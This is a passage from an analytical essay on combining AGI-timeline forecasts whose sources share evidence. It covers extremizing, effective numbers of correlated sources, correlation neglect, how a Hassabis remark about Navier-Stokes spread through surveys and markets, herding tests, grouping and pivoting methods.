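| Method | Essay and private evidence | Essay only |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, logarithmic pool or median | 52.9% | 42.9% |
| Extremized from 20% by a factor of 1.41 | 67.6% | 54.1% |
| Reports treated as independent | 95.8% | 87.1% |
| Correct joint answer | 71.7% | 42.9% |

In the first case, the correct extremizing factor is 1.54, so using 1.41, roughly Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for three sources, comes close to the right answer. In the second case, the sources are already right, so the correct factor is 1, and using 1.41 overshoots by 11 points.

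The reports don't show how much of the evidence is shared. Each source's evidence multiplied the odds by 4.5 in total, but that total can divide between the essay and the private evidence in many ways:

| Factor from the essay | Factor from each source's private evidence | Correct joint answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1 (none) | 52.9% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 71.7% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 91.0% |
| 1 (none) | 4.5 | 95.8% |

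All three sources report 52.9% in every row. Satopää and colleagues also concluded from their basket-of-coins example that anyone combining forecasts has to assume something about the overlap in evidence.

### What an average does with the essay

In log odds, each report is the sum of the starting point, the essay and the source's private evidence. A plain average of the three reports counts the starting point and the shared essay once each, as it should, but counts only a third of each piece of private evidence. Lichtendahl and colleagues describe the same fault in terms of the starting point, which gets too much weight relative to the new evidence because each forecast in the average already includes it.

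The fault is worse when the private evidence points against the shared evidence. Suppose the essay still triples the odds, but each of the three sources privately knows something that halves them. Each then reports 27.3%, up from an initial 20%. The correct joint answer is 8.6%, because three halvings outweigh one tripling. Averaging gives 27.3%, and extremizing away from 20% raises it to 30.7%. The buyer, whose precaution is worth its cost above 10%, would take it at either figure, but would not if she had all the evidence. Something like this could happen if specialists in several fields all accept the same general argument for early AGI while each knows of a separate obstacle in their own field.

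### Multiplying and extremizing

An average can undercount evidence, but it can't give the essay more weight than it had in a single report, as long as each source enters once. Multiplying the three sources' evidence, which produced the 95.8% figure, can give the essay more weight.

Multiplying the reported odds, as multiplicative pooling does, counts the starting point three times, along with the essay. In the model, this gives odds of 1.125³ = 1.42, or a probability of 58.7%. The result is less extreme only because three pessimistic starting points offset three copies of the essay. If the sources had only the essay, each would report 42.9%, but the same calculation would give 29.7%.

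Extremizing also overcounts shared evidence, but by less. A factor of 1.41 counts the essay 1.41 times and each piece of private evidence 0.47 times. The pool came close to 71.7% because overcounting the essay and undercounting the private evidence nearly cancelled out, which won't happen in general.

### Near-copies with their own weights

Averages do double count when the same forecast enters the pool more than once. Suppose that in the invented example, someone finds the insider's forecast again in an interview and adds it as a fourth source. The linear pool's chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 32.7% to 39.5%, although there is no new evidence. With pooled odds, the chance rises from 27.7% to 35.0%. The median protects a pool against one odd forecast, but not against several copies of it. Here it moves furthest, from 30% to 45%, and a third copy of the insider's forecast would take it to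 60%.

A partial copy of a forecast is harder to spot than an exact duplicate, because it differs a little from the original and appears under another name. Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, studies experts who talk to one another before they report. In one example, three experts start with forecasts of 1, 3 and 5. The one who said 5 talks to both of the others, who don't talk to each other. Each then reports the average of their own forecast and those they heard.

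The reports are 3, 4 and 3, so their average is 3.33 instead of 3. Each report has a third of the weight, but the well-connected expert's original forecast now has 44% of it, and the other two have 28% each. Fernandes proves that this kind of distortion is smallest when everyone talks to the same number of people. Among sparse networks, it is largest when everyone else talks only to one central expert. A widely read forecaster is in much the same position as that expert, but influences readers without being influenced by them.

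### Agreement mistaken for confirmation

Shared evidence can also mislead someone who never multiplies anything, because agreement can look like confirmation. People who have read the same essay will tend to agree whether or not it is right, so their three reports of 52.9% don't confirm each other as they would if the sources had reached them separately. If someone finds a flaw that makes the essay's argument worthless, all three forecasts should drop to 27.3% at once.

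Agreement that comes from shared evidence also removes a safeguard against overconfidence. A linear pool gets its extra width from disagreement among its sources, so when they rely on the same evidence, the pool stays narrow even if they are all overconfident.

Agreement is still a good sign when it follows a full exchange of evidence. If the experts in Fernandes's example had all talked to each other, each would have reported 3, and any one report would have contained what all three knew, so the second and third would have added nothing to the first.

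### How many sources a pool is worth

There is a standard way to express how much correlated sources add. Suppose *n* sources forecast a date, their errors all have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of their average's error adds up *n* terms for the sources' own errors and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs, then divides by *n*²:

variance of the average = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] / *n*² = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

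If the sources were independent, the average of *m* of them would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for *m* gives the *effective number of sources*:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives the formula. The effective number of sources never exceeds 1/*r*, however many there are.

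| Correlation of errors | 3 sources | 20 sources | Unlimited sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.50 | 6.90 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

Twenty sources with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth fewer than two independent ones. If each source's date has a typical error of 12 years, the average of all twenty has a typical error of 8.7 years. Someone who assumed independence would put it at 2.7 years and be far too confident. Clemen and Winkler call such limits "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explain geometrically why one more correlated expert usually adds very little.

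A source with independent errors adds much more than another correlated one. Adding one with the same typical error to the twenty raises the effective number from 1.9 to 2.9, a bigger gain than the last nineteen correlated sources provided together. This requires giving the new source about a third of the total weight. If all 21 sources count equally, the effective number rises only to 2.1, because the twenty similar sources carry almost all the weight.

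The formula is also related to extremizing. Lichtendahl and colleagues consider equally informative experts and let *r* stand for the correlation between what the experts know, rather than between their errors. On a scale similar to log odds, they find that the best weights on the experts add up to *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. The baseline gets 1 minus that sum, which is negative if the sum is more than 1. This amounts to extremizing by a factor roughly equal to the effective number of sources. For three experts, a factor of 1.41 is about right if *r* is 0.56.

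*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds similar limits when log odds are pooled. A pool of identical experts is no more accurate than one of them. When nearly calibrated experts are highly correlated, the best pool is usually close to a plain average.

### What correlation measures

Experts in many fields agree closely. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and salespeople forecast how many pages of advertising *Time* magazine would sell. All of them had the same five facts, and their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. The paper also cites correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

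These figures shouldn't go into the formula, because Broomell and Budescu analyze the correlation between experts' estimates, not between their errors. Estimates can agree because everyone is right. For example, two perfect forecasters would have perfectly correlated estimates even though neither made any errors.

Their model is more useful for explaining where correlation comes from. In it, each expert weighs a set of cues, such as test results or share prices, and adds some random error. Experts agree more when they weigh the cues similarly and when the cues themselves move together. If two experts each rely on a single, different cue and add no random error, their judgments will be as correlated as the two cues are. So forecasters who follow different AI benchmarks may still produce highly correlated forecasts if scores on those benchmarks rise together. Random error lowers the correlation,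 so a low correlation may reflect carelessness rather than independent thought.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured errors directly by asking three older language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Although different companies built the models, their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three together are worth about 1.2 independent models. For people, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, which would make twenty forecasters worth between three and seven independent forecasters.

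The figure of 0.77 probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro measures error as the probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), so a surprising outcome pushes everyone's error in the same direction. In the earlier example, two forecasters have separate clues that each point the right way 80% of the time. Their errors on this measure have a correlation of 0.64, even though they share no evidence. The formula would treat them as 1.2 forecasters, although together they have twice as much evidence as either has alone. All three models also gave "yes" too much probability, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a common fault.

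Nobody can calculate *r* for AGI, because the event hasn't happened and each source has at most one error to compare. Anyone combining the forecasts has to guess it from what the sources read and whom they listen to. Even a rough guess helps, since in the table, raising *r* from 0.1 to 0.3 more than halves the value of twenty sources.

### Correlation neglect

People often fail to allow for shared evidence even when they know exactly where it came from, a mistake known as *correlation neglect*. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested for it in the laboratory. Subjects estimated a hidden number and earned more the closer they came. Four equally reliable computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and the reports of three intermediaries, each of which had averaged A's estimate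 with that of B, C or D.

The instructions explained all this and included a diagram, so subjects in the second group could work back to the original estimates. In one round, the hidden number was 10 and the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0. The best answer was the average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88. Anyone who averaged those four figures gave computer A's estimate of 12 a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.2 in the second.

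Enke and Zimmermann scored every answer on a scale from 0, for using the evidence correctly, to 1, for taking the four figures at face value. One group of 47 people saw independent evidence and another group of 47 saw shared evidence, each for ten rounds. The median subject scored 0.05 with independent evidence and 0.68 with shared evidence. Tripling the stakes for two more groups of 47 made almost no difference, with medians of 0.02 and 0.65. Enke and Zimmermann also sorted the 94 people who saw shared evidence into two types. About 17% came close to the correct answers, and the other 83% averaged 0.79.

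Most subjects could do the arithmetic once they noticed the problem. In another version, the intermediaries multiplied three of the independent estimates by 1.5, and nearly everyone corrected for it. With the original shared evidence, a hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries were doing cut the median from 0.68 to 0.09, and telling people to work out the average of the computers' estimates cut it to zero.

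Trading didn't stop people from counting shared evidence more than once. Enke and Zimmermann had 288 other people trade assets worth the hidden number, in groups of eight, and told them the true value after each round. The median was still 0.69 among traders with shared evidence, compared with 0.04 among the rest. In the earlier version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) report that prices were too high when A's estimate was relatively high and too low when it was relatively low. A prediction market on AGI could therefore overreact to a popular essay, even if every trader knew that the others had read it.

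The 2013 version also describes a more natural test, in which subjects estimated German economic growth from two newspaper articles. The articles reported related forecasts by two research institutes, and many subjects again treated the forecasts as separate evidence.

Most of the laboratory subjects were students working on an abstract puzzle, so the size of the effect may be different for professional forecasters. But the students' task was easier in one respect, because they had a diagram of who had copied from whom. Anyone pooling AGI forecasts has to work that out themselves.

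## How much evidence do surveys, platforms and insiders have in common?

Many AGI forecasters publish their reasons along with their numbers, which partly shows what they have read. Surveys, platforms and reviews clearly draw on some of the same public measurements and statements. But nobody seems to have measured how strongly the errors in AGI forecasts are correlated.

### How one statement spread

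The best-documented case concerns mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 only one prize problem had fallen. A remark about another of them then passed through several forecasts:

1. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, and might do so within a year or a year and a half.
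2. In June 2025, the newspaper *El País* reported that the problem concerned the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.
3. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), those who gave high forecasts often cited Hassabis, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored or dismissed the remark.
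4. In November 2025, the panel published median forecasts of 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, put the 60% in their abstract.
5. A prediction market, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, linked to the *El País* article and an interview with Hassabis in its description. It gave a 22% chance.
6. In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues cited the panel's range of answers for 2040 in their RAND review, as evidence of how much experts disagree.

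A reader who consulted Hassabis, the panel and the market would have encountered the same remark in all three. It is less clear how much the remark moved the panel's median, because LEAP first asked the question after Hassabis had spoken. Some panelists may also have cited the remark because they were already optimistic.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland called the remark the biggest factor in a forecast of 40% by 2030, about twice the panel's median. Mayland had expected other panelists to give it more weight, but pointed out that some might never have seen it, even though it was widely reported.

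The remark also turned out to be good evidence. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Hassabis was right about the problem and only about two months too early, although a different company solved it.

### Shared measurements, people and mistakes

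For AGI itself, the most widely shared measurement is probably METR's *time horizon*, the length of task an AI system can complete with a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a human professional. METR reported in March 2025 that the horizon for 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Several forecasts build on that trend. The AI Futures Project used it in its original model to estimate when AI would take over coding. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) used it to argue that AI was unlikely to automate all AI research before 2028. Sarma and colleagues extended it to suggest that AI could carry out week-long projects by the late 2020s, or by early 2027 if a recent acceleration continued.

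LEAP's AGI survey also included a question about the time horizon. When the survey opened in April 2026, the horizon for 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model three days before the survey closed. Panelists who answered after that could have known that most of the increase expected for the year had already happened.

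Experts and superforecasters would also respond similarly to some future results. In a forecasting pilot, METR (2025) asked both groups how evaluation results would change their expectations of faster AI research. Both thought they would update little if AI beat humans at day-long research tasks, because many already expected that by 2027. They thought they would update more if AI succeeded at month-long projects.

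The sources share people as well as data. 80,000 Hours notes that Eli Lifland was a leader of Samotsvety and later worked on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, set one estimate in a 2026 forecast partly by deferring to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The RAND review discusses forecasts by Kokotajlo and Ajeya Cotra and thanks both for feedback. Their feedback may well have improved the review, but it also makes the review less independent.

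Sarma and colleagues nevertheless describe surveys, markets and computing-based models as independent methods, and treat their shared move towards earlier dates as a stronger signal for that reason. They also call a European assessment "independent" while describing it as "reviewing the same evidence". The record better supports their later warning that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

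A mistake in shared material can mislead a whole panel. LEAP told its respondents that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours, based on an early version of a study. Murphy and colleagues, using a later version of the study, now put the figure for November 2024 at 4.1%. Respondents who started from the 2% figure therefore started too low.

Forecasters can also make the same mistake in their own reasoning. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey underestimated progress on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI found that many of the respondents who explained their forecasts had overestimated how reluctant companies would be to report high scores.

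However, forecasters can give similar numbers for different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that the two groups usually gave similar forecasts, but the written reasons showed deep disagreement. For example, some panelists saw high company valuations and rapid data-centre construction as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in enough revenue to justify them.

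### Forecasting what other panelists will think

Some LEAP questions also link forecasters by asking them to predict one another's judgements. One asks what percentage of panelists will agree, by the end of 2030, that AI still has particular cognitive limitations. Another asks what percentage will say that progress by then best matches a "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" scenario.

The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have much more than a 55% chance of winning the election. The institute corrected its wording in December 2025. One of the panel's authors defended the format because it lets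 the institute reward accurate answers to questions that have no objective test.

The AGI question avoids this confusion by asking for the probability that most panelists will agree AGI exists, and the year they will agree. But panelists still have to forecast other people's opinions. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks the panel will take five years to recognise it should answer 2040. If panelists all judge the likely consensus from the same public debate, they may misjudge it in the same way.

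### What insiders know

Insiders are the most likely to have evidence that others lack. 80,000 Hours writes that company leaders can see the next generation of systems before anyone else. The Navier-Stokes result supports this, since OpenAI obtained it with a model that the public could not use.

Private evidence becomes shared once insiders talk about it. Hassabis's knowledge of DeepMind's work was private until January 2025, and panelists were using it by August. The AI Futures Project has also used surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Pooling an Anthropic executive's forecast with the AI Futures Project's could therefore count some of the same inside evidence twice.

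LEAP's experts include technical staff at leading AI companies. Murphy and colleagues found only small, rarely statistically significant differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. This is weak evidence that inside knowledge adds little, because many people in industry have never seen an unreleased model.

Most of the panel rejects the early dates that company leaders give. Private evidence may explain part of the gap, but selection effects and the need to raise money may also contribute. Sarma and colleagues add that the companies investing most heavily often make the boldest forecasts, so their spending isn't independent confirmation of what their leaders say.

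### Tests for herding

Forecasters are *herding* when they move towards one another's forecasts instead of relying on their own judgement. An analysis of 626 resolved Metaculus questions found little sign of it. The middle half of the forecasts on a question spanned an average of 22 percentage points when four people had answered and 21 points when 32 had. The span should have narrowed if later forecasters had been copying the crowd.

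The test covered yes/no questions that lasted less than a year. It could detect copying only if the copying increased as more people joined, so it could not detect whether everyone had read the same article beforehand. Metaculus itself sometimes shows forecasters an article. For example, it displayed a news story about Google's AI tools helping mathematicians beside the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), on which 230 people had forecast by November 2025.

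Forecasters might also copy language models. Spiro tested this using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. After the launch, the crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the answers that language models later gave. But the crowd was also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the models had no statistically significant influence. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so some copying remains possible.

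AGI forecasts from different sources have not always moved in the same direction either. In the year to February 2026, Metaculus's 25% and 50% dates for AGI each moved later by two years. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median for fully automated coding later by three to five years, mainly because it had improved its model, not because of new evidence. In spring 2026, by contrast, LEAP's experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had in summer 2025.

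This is decent evidence that the sources don't simply follow one another, but it would be stronger if the forecasts covered the same period and event. LEAP's second survey came two months after the Metaculus figures, and a larger impact by 2040 doesn't necessarily mean an earlier date for AGI.

### Shared news and correlated errors

Sources can also move together because they are responding correctly to the same news. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and Metaculus timelines also shortened sharply in those years. ChatGPT launched between the two surveys. The researchers surveyed in 2022 had not expected AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest, so they had good reason to revise their forecasts.

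If every source moves five years earlier for the same good reason, the pool should do so too.

To measure the correlation, one needs to know how wrong the forecasts were. Let σ² again be the variance of each forecaster's error, and *r* the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The part of the error that they share shifts all their forecasts equally and creates no disagreement, so

expected disagreement = (1 − *r*) × σ²

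where disagreement means the variance between their forecasts. *Experts' earning forecasts* uses a similar comparison to look for herding among financial analysts. For large US companies, the typical error was about ten times the spread between analysts, which by this formula implies a correlation of about 0.99. Analysts who had independently read the same misleading news could produce the same pattern, but their forecasts would add little to one another in either case.

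Murphy and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation for LEAP. Across the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, disagreement between people accounted for 51% of the total variation and each person's own uncertainty for 49%. If the panelists' stated uncertainty matches their real errors, σ² is 49 on this scale and the disagreement is 51, so the correlation is about zero. If they are overconfident, σ² is larger and so is the correlation:

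| Typical error compared with stated uncertainty | Implied correlation |
|---|---|
| The same | about 0 |
| 1.5 times as large | 0.54 |
| Twice as large | 0.74 |

These figures come from questions on topics such as electricity use and benchmark scores, so they are not estimates for AGI. They show that forecasters can disagree widely and still have highly correlated errors if they are overconfident. Some of LEAP's questions cover 2026 and 2027, and their outcomes will be the first direct check on how large the panel's errors are and how often its members share them.

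## How can a pool correct for overlapping evidence?

The simplest way to correct for double counting is to group sources that rely on the same evidence, which requires only a rough idea of what evidence each source uses. More precise methods need either a record of past errors or answers to questions that AGI surveys rarely include.

### Grouping similar sources

The person combining the forecasts first lists the data, documents and people each source relies on. She groups sources that rely mostly on the same ones, pools the forecasts within each group, and then pools the groups' results, counting each group as one source.

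In the invented example, a second copy of the insider's forecast raised the linear pool's chance of AGI by 2030 from 32.7% to 39.5%. Putting both copies in one group brings the chance back to 32.7%.

A plain average works well within a group of forecasters who share the same evidence, because they differ mostly in how they interpret it and in random error. Any extremizing should come after the groups are pooled.

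Giving every group the same weight is crude, but it helps, and it doesn't require knowing how correlated the sources are. In the earlier case of twenty correlated sources and one independent one, giving half the weight to the group of twenty and half to the independent source makes the pool worth 2.6 independent sources. The pool is worth 2.1 if all 21 sources count equally and 2.9 with the best possible weights.

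Some experimental evidence supports pooling groups. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes research in which small groups discussed a question and agreed on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of 5,180 individuals' answers. But the members of these groups had exchanged evidence, so the discussion may explain most of the improvement.

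AGI forecasters publish enough of their reasoning to be roughly grouped by shared evidence, but some fit in more than one group. The AI Futures Project uses METR's measurements, as Redwood Research does. It also has a forecaster in common with Samotsvety and some inside evidence in common with Anthropic's staff. It could reasonably be grouped with any of the three.

Grouping sources requires judgment, and someone could choose the groups to get the answer they want. Counting every source equally is also a judgment, since it puts each source in a group of its own. The best way to guard against biased grouping is to choose several plausible groupings before calculating anything, then publish the results of all of them.

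Suppose the invented example gains two more sources, a model based on benchmark trends that gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance and an expert panel that gives it 15%. Averaging within and then across groups gives:

| Grouping | Chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Every source separate | 32.6% |
| Insider and trend model; platform; panel and survey | 32.2% |
| Insider, trend model and platform; panel and survey | 29.1% |
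| Insider; everyone else | 42.9% |

The last grouping assumes that only the insider has seen non-public evidence. The buyer, whose threshold is 10%, should take her precaution under every grouping. Someone with a threshold of 40% would need to check more carefully whether the insider has separate evidence.

### Weights based on past errors

With a long enough record of resolved forecasts, one could calculate the weights instead of choosing groups. The standard method comes from Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981). It assumes that the sources' errors follow a joint bell-shaped distribution and average zero, and it picks the weights that give the pooled forecast the smallest error variance. For two sources, A and B, with typical errors σ_A and σ_B and a correlation *r* between their errors,

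weight on A = (σ_B² − *r*σ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2*r*σ_Aσ_B)

and B gets the rest. Suppose A forecasts 2035 with a typical error of 10 years, and B forecasts 2045 with a typical error of 15 years.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on A | Weight on B | Pooled date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 31% | 2038 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 14% | 2036 |
| 0.8 | 124% | −24% | 2033 |
| 0.9 | 164% | −64% | 2029 |

B's weight turns negative once the correlation exceeds σ_A/σ_B, which is 0.67 here. This makes sense because, at a correlation of 0.8, B is on average 1.2 years too late when A is one year too late. So if B's date is later than A's, both are probably too late, and the best estimate is earlier than either.

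B's weight is reliable only if the correlation is known precisely. If someone measures a correlation of 0.8 from 20 resolved forecasts, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.92, so B's weight could be anywhere from 11% to −78%.

In *Combining Economic Forecasts*, Clemen and Winkler (1986) tested the method on four well-known models of the US economy. They estimated the weights from the previous 20 quarters and forecast two measures of growth one to four quarters ahead. The plain average had the lower mean squared error in seven of the eight comparisons. In the worst case, the method's weights gave an error of 76.5, compared with 47.9 for the plain average. Weighting the models by accuracy alone, without the correlations, did about as well as the plain average.

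Estimating a single correlation for all pairs of sources can reduce the instability. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* reports that this beat other methods on economic and experimental forecasts with short records. With more data, modeling the correlations in detail can help. Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026) did this in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* for 85 people's answers to 180 questions. They got better Brier scores than similar models that assumed independence, which were overconfident.

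AGI sources have no track record that shows how their errors overlap, because no AGI forecast has resolved. Pooling five sources would require estimates of five typical errors and the ten correlations between them. Errors on benchmark questions could stand in for errors on AGI, but a forecaster who is good at predicting next year's scores may not be good at predicting AGI.

The formula is still useful with guessed correlations. Suppose three sources are equally accurate, two of them have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.3 with the third. The best weights are 27%, 27% and 46%. Grouping the two similar sources gives nearly the same weights, 25%, 25% and 50%, so it roughly approximates the formula without any arithmetic. If all the sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the best weights are equal, and the size of the correlation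 affects only how wide the pooled distribution should be.

### Extremizing according to the overlap

In the partial-information model that Satopää and colleagues built, each forecaster sees a share δ of all the evidence, and any two forecasters have a proportion λ of what they see in common. For *N* forecasters, the extremizing factor is

*d* = *γ*√(1 − δ) / √(1 − *γ*δ), where *γ* = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)λ]

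The expression for *γ* is the same as the one for the effective number of sources, with λ in place of the correlation of errors. The factor applies on a scale similar to log odds. If three forecasters each see a fifth of the evidence and their average forecast is 70%, the result depends heavily on the overlap:

| Evidence that any two share | Extremizing factor | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
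| None | 4.24 | 98.7% |
| Half | 1.60 | 80.0% |
| Nine tenths | 1.08 | 71.5% |

Satopää and colleagues' method can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts of a single event, without past results. Forecasters who know more tend to be further from 50%, and forecasters who share more evidence tend to agree. On 123 geopolitical events, with 17 to 34 superforecasters answering each question, the method had a Brier score of 0.123, compared with 0.132 for averaging the probabilities and 0.128 for averaging the log odds.

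This would be a poor way to estimate the overlap between AGI sources. A pool of four or five is small, and the sources disagree so much that the model would estimate little shared evidence and extremize heavily. But they may disagree because they interpret the same evidence differently, or because some are overconfident. The model assumes that every forecaster is calibrated and starts from 50%, and this version never moves a pool back towards the baseline, even when anti-extremizing would be right. It is safer to choose a few plausible values of λ by hand and see how much the answer changes.

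### Asking people what others will say

Forecasters usually know something about what other forecasters have read, and two methods use that knowledge. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Their method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

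Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The minority who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outvoted. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, which makes it the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct.

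Across 490 questions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and was only 14% for general knowledge. The questions about art prices show how a vote can count shared evidence repeatedly. Everyone knows that expensive works are rare, so each person leans towards a low price. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of putting the price above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time.

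*Surprisingly-Popular Forecasting of Range Variables* (Servan-Schreiber and Balick, 2021) adapted the rule to whole distributions for the forecasting company Hypermind. In a contest on AI progress up to 2030, 59 people each drew one distribution for their own forecast and another for what they thought the crowd would say. The calculation divides one small probability by another, so it needed several arbitrary limits to keep the results from becoming extremely large. For example, it split the possible outcomes into small ranges and ignored a forecaster in any range to which they gave less than 5%.

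*Pivoting* is simpler. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for a forecast and for a guess at the average of everyone else's forecasts. Suppose many people have read an essay that points to AGI in 2030. Each also has some private evidence, and all the private evidence together points, correctly, to 2048. If everyone gives the essay two thirds of the weight, the average forecast is

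⅔ × 2030 + ⅓ × 2048 = 2036

Peker (2022) points out in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments* that recruiting more forecasters doesn't correct for shared evidence, such as an essay they have all read, because each new forecast includes it again.

The guesses about other people reveal the problem. Each person knows that the others have read the essay, but not what else they know. The best guess at the others' private evidence is one's own forecast, so the average guess is

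⅔ × 2030 + ⅓ × 2036 = 2032

The real average is four years later than people guessed, so the private evidence points to a later date than the essay does. The *minimal pivot* moves the average by this gap, to 2040. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes the *neutral pivot*, which moves it by twice the gap, to 2044. The full correction is the gap divided by the weight on private evidence. Here that is 4 ÷ ⅓ = 12 years, which gives 2048, but the person pooling the forecasts doesn't know that weight.

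Since the weight can't be more than 1, the right correction for a large crowd is at least as big as the gap. If the right correction equals the gap, the neutral pivot, which corrects by twice the gap, overshoots by as much as the plain average falls short. Rilling proves that, for a large crowd, twice the gap is the largest correction that never gives a higher expected squared error than the plain average, whatever the mix of shared and private evidence.

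With only three forecasters, however, the essay is worth as much as two of their three pieces of private evidence, so the best answer is (2 × 2030 + 3 × 2048) / 5, or about 2041. The minimal pivot is close to that, but the neutral pivot is three years too late.

Rilling compared the methods on twelve sets of data. In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, people saw some flips of a biased coin and predicted how many of 100 further flips would be heads. These are some of the typical errors:

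| Task | Plain average | Minimal pivot | Neutral pivot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, everyone also sees private flips | 7.5 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Coin, only some people see private flips | 12.8 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Grocery prices | 8.9 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Basketball, round of 64 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| Basketball, round of 16 | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |

The neutral pivot beat the plain average on all twelve sets, and the median did worse than the plain average on ten. However, the only real-world events that people had to forecast were basketball games, where the neutral pivot improved on the plain average by only 1 to 3%. The gains were much larger on tasks such as trivia and coin flips, which are less like forecasting AGI.

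To use pivoting, AGI surveys would need to add a question asking respondents to guess what others are forecasting now. LEAP instead asks its panelists what the panel will conclude in 2030. Respondents would also have to answer before seeing anyone else's forecasts. On a platform that displays the crowd's forecast, everyone can guess the average correctly, so the gap between the average guess and the average forecast is zero and pivoting changes nothing, however much evidence people share.

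In *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean*, Powell, Satopää and colleagues look for an informed minority without asking forecasters extra questions, by checking whether the forecasts have a long tail on one side. They use resolved questions to learn whether such minorities tend to be right. On 462 geopolitical events, this lowered the Brier score to 0.046, from 0.061 for an ordinary extremized average and 0.098 for a plain average. With AGI, the people in the tail might be insiders who know more or enthusiasts who know less, and there are no resolved AGI questions to show which.

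### Asking for the evidence separately

*Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) argues that the task is to combine people's evidence, and that their probabilities alone don't reveal enough about that evidence. A survey could ask for some of it directly.

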